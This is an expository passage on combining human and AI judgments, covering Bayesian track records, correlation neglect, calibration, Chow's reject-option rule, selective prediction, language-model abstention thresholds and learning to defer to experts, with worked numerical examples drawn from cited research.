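When a new model has a very short record, the reviewer can describe her belief about its accuracy with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is set by two parameters, a and b. If she starts with a = 1 and b = 1, every accuracy is equally plausible. She then adds 1 to a for every right answer and 1 to b for every wrong one. Her probability that the next answer is right is the mean of the distribution, a/(a + b).

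Two right answers and no wrong ones give a = 3 and b = 1, while twenty-nine right answers and nine wrong ones give a = 30 and b = 10. Both records have a mean of 0.75, and they are equally good for a single decision. This is because the expected payoff of accepting, p(1 + β) − β, is linear in p, so averaging it over the possible accuracies gives the same result as using the average accuracy. At β = 4, accepting would lose 0.25 points on average with either record, so with r = 0 she should abstain.

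If she will use the model on thousands of sentences, a model with the short record is worth more to her than one with the long record. The chance that the model's accuracy is above the 80% she needs is 49% after two answers and 24% after 38. Suppose she eventually learns the true accuracy, and from then on accepts every answer if the accuracy is above 80% and abstains otherwise. She will then earn an average of 0.26 points per sentence if she started from the short record and 0.04 if she started from the long one.

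She may therefore gain by accepting some early answers at an expected loss, or by paying to check them, because the outcomes will improve her later decisions. A new outcome also changes the short record more than the long one. One more right answer raises the short record's mean from 0.75 to 0.80, but the long record's mean only to 0.756. She gains nothing from this if she is reviewing her last sentence or never finds out whether the model was right.

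### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many decision-makers find out whether the model was right only if they make certain choices. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, doesn't learn whether the borrower would have repaid it.

Suppose a model recommends approving 1,000 loan applicants, 800 of whom would repay. A loan officer refuses 200 applicants she has doubts about, half of whom would have repaid. Of the 800 loans she makes, 700 are repaid. Judged by those loans alone, the model appears to be right 87.5% of the time, although only 80% of its recommendations are right.

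The error also affects the cases where she most needs a good estimate. When she has doubts about an applicant, the model's recommendation is right half the time. If she starts from the apparent 87.5% and adjusts for her doubts with Bayes' rule, she gets 64%. Her doubts had already raised that 87.5% figure by keeping bad loans out of the record, so she needs to start from the record on all 1,000 recommendations.

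A second bias comes from early bad luck. Take a reviewer with β = 1 and r = 0 who starts with a = b = 1 and tries the model once. If its answer is wrong, her estimate falls to one in three and she stops accepting. If she sees outcomes only for answers she accepts, she will never find out that her estimate was too low. With a model that is right 95% of the time, one reviewer in twenty would give up on it after the first answer. A reviewer who overestimates the model keeps using it, so she sees its errors and lowers her estimate.

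The remedy for both biases is to find out the truth for a random sample of all cases, including those where the person overrode the model or abstained. This is easy enough for sentences, because somebody can check them later. For loans, it means lending to some applicants whom the officer would have refused.

### Evidence the reviewer already has

Independent errors are plausible when the reviewer and the model use different evidence, but the two often read the same sentence and web pages. Suppose the model is 80% confident, that figure already reflects everything the reviewer can see, and she is right 80% of the time. If she agrees, the independent formula raises p to 94%, even though her agreement adds no information and the right figure is still 80%. With β = 9, she would accept, expecting to gain 0.41 points, but would lose 1 point on average.

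Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model already gives the best possible probabilities from the evidence it shares with a human, combining them with the human's informative answer as if the two were independent makes the probabilities wrong. To test how much the model's calibration matters, they made an image classifier's confidence scores more or less extreme, then combined each version with human labels from a set of 28,997 labels by 145 people. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination.

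A further test used photographs of skin lesions, with other programs simulating the people. When the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, the best-calibrated model produced the best combination. When the simulated person judged the same photograph as the model, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. This pattern fits the theory, but because the people were simulated, the test is evidence about the formula and doesn't show how doctors combine what they see.

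#### The value of advice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses shared evidence in more detail. It defines the *marginal value* of advice as how much the advice improves on the best result a person could achieve with her own evidence alone. This can differ greatly from what the advice is worth to someone with no evidence. In the 90% and 80% example, if β = 1, the advice is worth 0.8 points per sentence to someone with no evidence but adds only 0.2 for the reviewer. If β = 4, it is worth 0.5 to someone with no evidence but adds 0.64 for the reviewer, because she only breaks even on her own.

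Their example of a rare disease shows how advice can be worth more to somebody who already has evidence. The disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their flags are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed. Among 100,000 patients:

| Flagged by | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
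|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Both | 49 | 10 | 83.1% |

If treatment makes sense only when a patient has more than a 50% chance of needing it, neither flag alone is enough to justify treatment, but the two together identify 49 of the 100 patients who need it.

Suppose the doctor and the model look at the same scan and always flag the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the flags are independent will believe the chance is 83.1% and will treat 1,069 patients, 70 of whom have the disease. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*, and experiments on how people form beliefs have found it repeatedly.

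Amin and colleagues split the benefit a person really gets from advice into two parts:

realised benefit = marginal value of the advice − loss from misusing it

An ideal decision-maker loses nothing through misuse, so advice can't hurt her. Advice makes anyone else worse off when they lose more by misusing it than they gain from the information it contains.

#### How much overlap is too much

To see when that happens, they treat evidence as a large pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity. The person and the model each use some of the cues and report an average. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. If the model uses ten cues and the person has four of them, λ is 0.4. A source's strength is its precision (one divided by the variance of its error), which grows in proportion to the number of cues it uses.

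The person in the paper's model knows how strong both sources are, and her only mistake is to treat them as independent. The next table shows the average squared error of an estimate, calculated with the paper's formulas, so lower is better. Her own evidence and what she knew before seeing any cues each have a strength of 1, and her error without advice is 0.500.

| Overlap λ | Strength of model | Ideal person with advice | Person who neglects overlap | Model alone | Best without an ideal person |
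|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.440 | 0.667 | Person with advice |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.304 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Person with advice |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.250 | Model alone |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.833 | Person without advice |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.500 | Person with advice |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.400 | Model alone |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.536 | 0.667 | Person without advice |
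| 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.472 | 0.517 | 0.476 | Model alone |

When the overlap is below one half, advice always helps, even if the person ignores the overlap. Most of what the model adds is new to her, so she gains more than she loses by double counting. Above one half, advice from a weak model does harm. With λ = 0.85 and a strength of 0.5, the information in the advice is worth 0.004, but the person loses 0.040 by misusing it.

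With these numbers, a stronger model can still make up for the double counting up to an overlap of 0.75. Above that, giving the person advice is never the best arrangement. She should work alone if the model is weaker than she is, and the model should work alone if it is stronger.

Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays about the same as models improve, because a better model draws more cues from the same accessible pool, and the person knows a fixed share of that pool. This argument holds only if the model picks up new cues more or less at random. They acknowledge that λ would change if the model gained access to new kinds of data or people began looking at different things.

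They also conclude that replacing the person is inevitable if models keep improving and people keep using advice in the same way. But in their set-up, at λ = 0.25, the model alone overtakes the advised person only at a strength of about 2.6, so it would never do so if all the evidence a model could ever access amounted to a strength of 2. The ideal person with advice also does better than the model alone in every row of the table, so the case for replacing people in this set-up depends on people misusing advice.

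The exact boundaries, such as one half, depend on the assumptions that errors follow a normal distribution and that the loss is the square of the error. The squared loss matters a great deal for someone like the reviewer, because it penalizes any overconfidence, while her payoffs change only if overconfidence moves p across a threshold. If β = 1 and she believes that a shared answer has a 94% chance of being right when the true figure is 80%, she enters the same answer either way and loses nothing. The boundary of one half therefore can't be applied to her work. The split into information gained and loss from misuse doesn't depend on these assumptions, and neither does the result that advice can't hurt the ideal person.

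The marginal value of the advice can also be estimated directly, in the payoffs of the task. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, start from the idea that any information a person uses should show up in her decisions. They train one program to predict the true answer from her decisions alone, and another to predict it from her decisions and the advice. They then use each program's probabilities to calculate the best action in each case. The estimate is the difference in average payoff between the two sets of actions. This method needs past cases that record her decision, the model's advice and the true answer.

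### Why separate track records aren't enough

An institution may know how well calibrated the model is and how well calibrated the reviewer is, without knowing how their answers go together. Even a model with perfect calibration can mislead her then. Suppose it reports only two levels of confidence, and she feels sure about half the sentences at each level and unsure about the rest. The model's answers are right at these rates:

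| Model's confidence | Reviewer unsure | Reviewer sure | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The confidence figures match the last column, so the model is calibrated. But when the reviewer is unsure, the model's 60% answers are more reliable than its 80% answers. If she needs p to be at least 0.75, she should then accept the 60% answers and reject the 80% ones, although the displayed confidence suggests the opposite.

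*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that calibrated confidence can leave a rational person unable to make the best decisions, because she trusts higher figures more. The paper's remedy is *alignment* between the model's confidence and the person's own, so that higher confidence doesn't go with a lower chance of being right. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that the 703 participants in an online card game did better when the model's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Alignment also helps people learn the best policy from experience more quickly, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*.

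#### An impossibility result

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that if a fixed rule combines two calibrated probabilities without any of this joint information, and never does worse than the less accurate source, it must essentially always follow the same source. The result applies to questions with two possible answers when the aim is to be right as often as possible. Averaging the probabilities, or following whichever source is more confident, can therefore be less accurate than either source alone in some situations.

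The proof constructs a case where the rule fails. The example below uses the same method and has 34 sentences. The probabilities are each source's chance that the sentence is accurate.

| Sentences | Truth | Model | Reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Inaccurate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 12 | Accurate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Accurate | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Inaccurate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
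| 12 | Accurate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Accurate | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

The model and the reviewer are both perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 15 sentences to which the model gives a 0.8 probability of being accurate, 12 are accurate. Relying on either one's probabilities alone gets 29 of the 34 sentences right. The average of their probabilities is above one half for every sentence, so averaging labels all 34 accurate and gets only 28 right. Following whichever of the two is more confident gets the same 28 right.

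Someone with a record of how often sentences were accurate for each combination of model and reviewer probabilities would get all 34 right, because a sentence that gets 0.8 from one and 0.4 from the other is always inaccurate. Calibration guarantees that 80% of the sentences the model gives 0.8 are accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that rate among the ones the reviewer gives 0.4.

The theorem's one exception is when a calibrated source gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That source is then always right, whatever probability the other source gives, so it is safe to follow. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the two sources disagree.

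The result concerns what a rule can guarantee, so a rule like averaging could still work well in most real situations. It covers only fixed rules that never abstain, and only scoring that counts every error equally. With squared error, for instance, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate source. Peng and colleagues find that the methods shown to combine sources reliably depended either on independence, as in majority votes of independent jurors, or on data about how the sources behave together.

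#### Planning for the worst case

If no joint data exist, a cautious decision-maker can choose the rule with the best guaranteed payoff. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies a decision-maker who knows exactly how each source behaves but not how the sources are correlated. In its example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment gains 30 points with Covid and loses 20 with flu. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough gains 8.5 points per patient on average, and treating everyone without a fever gains 6.5. Because nobody has studied the two symptoms together, no rule that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5.

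With two possible states and two possible actions, a decision-maker always gets the best guarantee by using the best source and ignoring the others. Adding a third action, such as abstaining, can make a second source useful. The decision-maker then makes two comparisons, "inaccurate" against abstaining and abstaining against "accurate", and uses the better source for each.

In the 90% and 80% example, the model is better at both comparisons, so the cautious policy is to accept its answer every time. With β = 4, that earns 0.5 points per sentence regardless of how the errors are related. Entering an answer only when the reviewer and the model agree earns 0.64 if their errors are independent, but 0.4 if the reviewer also makes every mistake that the model makes. The two policies earn the same when both the reviewer and the model are wrong on about 67 sentences in 1,000. They would both be wrong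 on 20 if their errors were independent and on 100 if the reviewer made all of the model's mistakes, so checking the truth of 1,000 past sentences should be enough to show which policy is better.

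## Models that withhold uncertain answers

So far, the person has seen every answer the model produced and decided what to do with it. A developer can also build a model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this *selective prediction*, or classification with a *reject option*.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a model that can withhold its answer in 1970. His scheme assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to an error and d to a withheld answer. If the most likely answer has probability m, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − m, its chance of being wrong. The model should therefore answer when 1 − m ≤ d, or equivalently when m ≥ 1 − d. If d = 0.2, the model should answer only when its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

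This is the reviewer's choice between accepting and abstaining, in different units. In her payoffs, a wrong answer is worse than a right one by 1 + β points, and abstaining is worse than a right answer by 1 − r. Dividing both by 1 + β makes the cost of an error 1 and gives

d = (1 − r)/(1 + β).

The model's threshold, 1 − d, is then (β + r)/(1 + β), the same as hers. With β = 4 and r = 0, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

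As d rises, the model answers more cases and makes more errors. If its probabilities are correct, an institution can use them to forecast how many errors a new threshold will produce before checking any cases. For example, 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 80% will contain about 30 errors.

### Coverage and risk

Suppose the fact-checking model can sort sentences into four groups of equal size but cannot distinguish between sentences within a group. Its answers are right for 98% of sentences in the first group, 90% in the second, 70% in the third and 55% in the fourth. With β = 4 and r = 0, an answer is worth 0.90 points on average in the 98% group, 0.50 in the 90% group, −0.50 in the 70% group and −1.25 in the 55% group.

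For a model that withholds uncertain answers, *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 25% | 2% | 0.225 |
| 98% and 90% | 50% | 6% | 0.350 |
| 98%, 90% and 70% | 75% | 14% | 0.225 |
| All four | 100% | 21.75% | −0.0875 |

The best policy is to answer only the 98% and 90% groups, as Chow's rule requires. It earns 0.35 points per case, counting each withheld answer as zero. Answering everything loses 0.0875 points per case, although the model is right on 78% of sentences.

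The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at every level of coverage. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. To calculate this area from past cases, they rank the answers from most to least certain, find the error rate for the top answer, the top two, and so on down to the whole list, and then average these rates.

Suppose a model ranks four answers by confidence, and one of them is wrong. If the wrong answer ranks last, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area under the risk-coverage curve is their average, 0.06. If it ranks first, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52. The model's accuracy is 75% in both cases, so the area reflects how well the model ranks its answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. But the area gives equal weight to every level of coverage,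 and an institution with known payoffs will use only one of them.

### Choosing a target

To use Chow's rule, an institution has to measure errors and withheld answers on the same scale. This can be difficult if, for example, an error harms a patient and a withheld answer takes up a doctor's time. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek compare three possible objectives:

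- minimise the total cost of errors and withheld answers, as Chow does;
- answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk within a limit;
- make selective risk as low as possible while answering a required share of cases.

The same kind of policy is provably best for all of these objectives. The model answers when its chance of error is below a cut-off, withholds the answer when that chance is above it, and may have to choose at random when the two are equal. Only the cut-off depends on the objective.

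Suppose a manager sets a risk limit of 10% in the four-group example. Out of 100 sentences, the model answers the 50 in the 98% and 90% groups with 3 errors on average, and the limit allows 5. Each answer from the 70% group adds 0.3 errors on average but raises the number allowed by only 0.1, so 10 more answers use up the 2 spare errors. The model therefore answers 60 sentences, including 10 chosen at random from the 25 in the 70% group.

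Those 10 answers lose half a point each on average, which lowers the payoff from 0.35 to 0.30 per case. This happens because the limit applies to the average error rate, so when some answers are very reliable, the model can also give answers that aren't worth giving and stay within the limit.

A manager who knows Chow's rule could make a worse mistake. She might reason that she should set the risk limit at 20% because an answer is worth giving if its chance of being wrong is at most 20%. The model would then answer 93% of sentences and earn zero, the same as if it had withheld every answer. To get the best policy, she has to set the limit at 6%, the average error rate of the answers worth giving.

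The right limit also changes with the mix of cases. If the 98% group grew to 40% of sentences and the 90% group shrank to 10%, the right limit would be 3.6%, while Chow's cut-off would still be a 20% chance of error. An institution that knows its payoffs should therefore apply a threshold to each case. If it doesn't know them, it can still work out which payoffs would justify its target. Under the 10% limit, the model answers only some of the sentences in the 70% group, so the limit is the best policy for someone who neither gains nor loses by answering them. With r = 0, this implies a loss of 2.33 points from a wrong answer. If the manager believes the loss is 4 points, the limit is too loose.

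A required coverage also implies a price. Answering 75% of sentences is best only if a wrong answer loses between 1.22 and 2.33 points.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. In practice they are estimates, and an error does harm only if it moves a case across the threshold. With β = 4, a model that assigns 95% to an answer with an 85% chance of being right loses no points, because it should give that answer anyway. If it assigns 85% to an answer with a 75% chance, it loses an average of 0.25 points by giving an answer it should withhold.

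Suppose the model is overconfident and reports 99%, 95%, 88% and 82% for the four groups. With a threshold of 80%, it answers every case and loses 0.0875 points per case. But the groups are still in the right order, so a developer who checks enough past cases can move the threshold to between 88% and 95% and earn 0.35 points per case again. Franc and colleagues use the term *proper uncertainty score* for any score that ranks cases correctly by their chance of error. Such a score is enough for all three objectives if someone adjusts the threshold to suit it.

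One confidence threshold isn't enough if the model is overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others. Suppose it labels 100 sentences "accurate" with 85% confidence and gets 75 of them right, and labels another 100 "inaccurate" with 75% confidence and gets 85 of them right.

| Threshold for "accurate" | Threshold for "inaccurate" | Answers given | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
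| 80% | 80% | 100 "accurate" | −25 |
| 75% | 75% | All 200 | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | 100 "inaccurate" | 25 |

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto studied how errors in estimated probabilities affect Chow's rule, and in 2000 they proposed a separate threshold for each class, as in the last row. Setting these thresholds requires enough checked cases of each class. The thresholds also can't correct errors that vary among cases with the same answer and confidence.

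Another approach is to train a second program to score how likely the first is to be wrong. Franc and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The simpler one predicts the loss on each case directly. The other penalises each error by the number of cases that the score ranks as equally or less certain, so an error near the top of the list is penalised most. This approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve and is easier to train on. (They claim that the area is never more than twice the penalty, but the list of four answers with its error at the top is a counterexample. Its area is 0.52 and its penalty is 0.25.)

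### How far real models are from a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. A model with accuracy a on all cases could then answer a share a of them without errors. At a higher coverage c, some of its answers would be wrong, and its accuracy on the cases it answered would be a/c.

The four-group model has an accuracy of 78.25%, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 78.25% of sentences without error. With its actual ranking, it is right on 94% of its answers at 50% coverage and 86% at 75% coverage, which is 6 and 14 percentage points below a perfect ranking. The same evidence can't produce a better ranking, because the model already puts the four groups in the right order and can't distinguish the sentences within each group.

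Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise, where the evidence doesn't settle what the right answer is;
- a model too simple to find the best answer from the evidence;
- a ranking that puts less reliable answers ahead of more reliable ones;
- chance variation, because the set of test cases is finite;
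- practical faults, such as incomplete training or new cases that differ from the training data.

They use the sum of the five terms as an upper bound on the gap, but the terms can overlap. Suppose the four-group model's answers are the best available, but it answers the 70% and 55% groups first. At 50% coverage, its accuracy is 62.5% and the gap is 37.5 points. The noise term alone equals the whole gap, and the ranking term adds another 31.5 points. The list is therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with a model than for measuring how much each term contributes to the gap.

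#### Calibration and ranking

Correcting a model's confidence figures often leaves its ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. The model then answers the same cases at each level of coverage, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

*Temperature scaling*, a common correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With three or more possible answers, this can change the ranking of cases by confidence. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, scaling lowers the confidence figure for one case from 0.576 to 0.411 and for another from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. They find that such swaps require unusual combinations of scores.

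Calibration still matters for Chow's rule. How well a model ranks its answers by confidence determines which combinations of coverage and risk it can achieve, and calibration helps the developer choose the right one. A model can rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated, or vice versa.

#### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot tested these ideas mainly on image classifiers. On photographs in 100 categories and on pictures of car models, larger neural networks came closer to a perfect ranking than a small one. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower for images whose labels people disagreed about. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that gap the most, because averaging can change the order of the cases.

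The gap also grew when the test images differed from the training data. For photographs corrupted with noise, blur and simulated weather, it widened as the corruption became more severe. It also widened when a cancer detection model was tested on images from a different hospital system. A model makes more errors on such images, and withholding its least confident answers removes fewer of them.

In a smaller experiment, two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 took two multiple-choice tests. The next table shows the area between each model's curve and the perfect one. The last column gives the area that a random ranking would produce on average, which is −a ln a for accuracy a. This column isn't from the paper.

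| Test | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Area of gap | Area with random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. But the gap is 35% to 37% of the random figure in every row, so the larger model seems to benefit from being right more often rather than from ranking its answers better.

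For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking gives an average area of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so the model's confidence was probably little help on the noisy questions, where a person would most want to know when to distrust it.

### Language models and stated penalties

A language model can withhold an answer by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Most of the tests they examined reward such guesses, since even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

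Kalai and colleagues argue that these inventions aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. A system that used only stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent a fact. Its selective risk would be close to zero, but it would have almost no coverage on most people's questions.

To reward a better balance, they base the penalty for a wrong answer on a confidence threshold t, and set it at t/(1 − t). Putting β = t/(1 − t) and r = 0 into the accept-or-abstain threshold gives t, so answering is best only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

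They want each question to state its confidence threshold, just as some national exams have told candidates the penalty for wrong answers. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often will do better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains will do better when it is low. If the test states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty level by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. They call this *behavioural calibration*. Testing it requires only comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, so the model never has to report a probability.

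#### Do models follow the threshold?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, tested four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the test. Models earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so the best policy was again to answer only when the chance of being right exceeded t. The models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

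Moon tested smaller open models in more detail, using 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were short and factual, and the models were right on 35% to 61% of them when they had to answer. At t = 0.75, all 12 did worse under the stated rule than they would have by always abstaining.

How often the models abstained depended much more on the wording of the request than on the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the average abstention rate was 20%, but it rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point with that line and lowered it slightly without it.

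One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. It could not have been following the rule in those cases unless its confidence changed. An evaluator who saw only the 91% abstention rate could easily have concluded that the models were following the rule.

Moon then had a separate program apply the threshold. The program prompted the model in a new chat to judge whether its answer was correct, and took the probability the model assigned to "correct". It recalibrated that probability using questions with known answers, and gave the model's answer only if the recalibrated probability was above t. The gains in the next table are average points per question above the score for always abstaining. Perfect selection means giving every right answer and withholding every wrong one.

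| t | Coverage with "I abstain" line | Coverage with separate program | Gain with line | Gain with program | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the program did better than the added line for all 12 models, but it earned only 39% of what perfect selection would have. At t = 0.75, the difference between the program and the line was too small to be sure of. At t = 0.9, neither differed much from always abstaining.

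These gains also depended on recalibrating with answers to the same set of questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and used the program on PopQA, the program did worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75. With the two sets swapped, it was overcautious but still did better than the added line at t = 0.5. Without recalibration, the program scored 0.65 points per question at t = 0.75, while always abstaining would have scored 0.75.

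Training a model to follow the threshold had mixed results. One model, trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training the same model with four thresholds fixed this. But in both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question made the model give almost all the answers it had learned to withhold at a threshold of 0.75.

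Moon's main results are for small models, and larger ones may respond better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined a larger model, Gemma 27B. With no threshold in its instructions, the model tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. If that confidence is calibrated and r = 0, this is the best policy when a wrong answer loses 0.63 points. When the instructions gave a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its confidence too little weight. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to be equally willing to answer.

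### What the recipient should infer from silence

When a model withholds its answer from a person who still has to make the decision, she can learn something from that, but what she should infer depends on why the model withheld it. Under Chow's rule with β = 4 and r = 0, the four-group model withholds its answers for the 70% and 55% groups, so a withheld answer has an average 62.5% chance of being right. If the developer has limited coverage to 25%, the model also withholds its answers for the 90% group, and the average chance rises to 72%. If the model withholds answers at random, the average chance is 78%, the same as for all its answers, so she learns nothing from the withholding.

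Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution might use uncertainty as an excuse to withhold decisions from people it would prefer not to serve. Someone who sees only that there is no answer can't tell this from real uncertainty.

When a model withholds an answer, that can be evidence about the case. Suppose 95% of sentences are accurate, and a calibrated model withholds its answer when the probability that a sentence is accurate is between 20% and 80%. Without the model, a reviewer who knows only the 95% base rate would enter "accurate". If the model withholds its answer, she knows the probability is at most 80%, so with β = 4 and r = 0 she should abstain too.

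She may also need to lower her estimate of q, her own chance of being right, when the model is silent. In the earlier example, she was right on 95% of easy sentences and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the model is silent on 10% of the easy sentences and 50% of the hard ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it is silent on 50 easy and 250 hard ones, and she would be right on 210 of those 300. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, q falls from 0.80 to 0.70 when the model is silent. q remains 0.95 if she can see that the sentence is easy and the model's silence on easy sentences is unrelated to her errors.

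An ideal recipient would still prefer to see the answer and its confidence. Chow's threshold is right for a model whose answer is final, but someone with her own evidence can use weaker answers. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 sentences from the 70% group, half of which are accurate, and is right on 80% of them, with errors independent of the model's. She and the model agree on 620 sentences and are both right on 560 of them.

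With β = 4, she earns 0.32 points per sentence by entering the answer when she and the model agree and abstaining when they disagree, or 0.12 after subtracting 0.2 for her effort. If the model withholds its answers because 70% is below the threshold, her best option is to abstain on every sentence and earn nothing. Withholding an answer from the decision-maker can help only if she would misuse it.

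## Learning to defer: choosing between the model and an expert

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every withheld answer, whoever handles the case afterwards. But if an expert handles it, the expected loss depends on how likely she is to get that case right. *Learning to defer*, in which a system sends some cases to an expert and keeps the others, takes this into account. For each input x, such as a sentence or a scan, the system incurs a penalty of 1 if whoever decides is wrong, and a consultation fee f if it called the expert. In most versions, neither the system nor the expert can abstain.

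### The optimal rule

A classifier gives a probability to each possible answer, or class. Let m be the highest of these probabilities, and let e be the expert's chance of being right, given everything the system can see about the case. If both figures are correct:

- keeping the case has an expected penalty of 1 − m;
- passing it to the expert has an expected penalty of 1 − e + f.

The system should therefore defer when e − f > m. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this for the case without a fee and notes that a fee is easy to add. In the reviewer's payoffs, f equals c/(1 + β), so the rule is the earlier comparison between accepting and overriding, except that the system makes it before the expert has looked at the case.

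Suppose a nurse is the expert for the fact-checking model, and f is 0.04 (as β = 4 and c = 0.2 imply). The next table compares the deferral rule with a fixed rejection cost of 0.2.

| Sentence about | Model (m) | Nurse (e) | Fixed cost of 0.2 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common drug | 70% | 95% | Pass on | Pass on |
| Tax law | 70% | 60% | Pass on | Keep |
| A drug dose | 90% | 99% | Keep | Pass on |

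The model is equally unsure about the common drug and tax law, so a rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining treats them alike. The deferral rule sends the nurse the sentence about the drug but keeps the one about tax law, where the nurse is likely to do worse than the model. It also sends the nurse the sentence about the dose, although the model is 90% sure, because the nurse is better by more than the fee. The average penalty over the three sentences is 0.15 with the deferral rule, compared with 0.21 if the nurse gets every sentence the fixed-penalty rule rejects.

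Two things can make e higher than m. First, the expert may have evidence that the model lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that this is the only way to beat a model whose m is the true probability of the most likely answer given x, because nobody who sees only x can be right more often. Second, real models do not make the best possible use of x, so an expert may do better even with the same information.

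Her private evidence also makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the model is right on 80% of all drug sentences. The nurse is right on 95% of sentences about drugs she has given to patients, which make up half the total, and on 60% of the rest. With no fee, the best policy sends her the drugs she knows and gets 87.5% right. But a system with no information about which drugs she knows can use only her average of 77.5%, so it assigns every sentence to the model and gets 80% right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system's estimates must be detailed enough to identify the cases where each party is better. When the expert's advantage depends on something the system can't observe, more training data won't recover the lost accuracy.

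### Learning the rule from data

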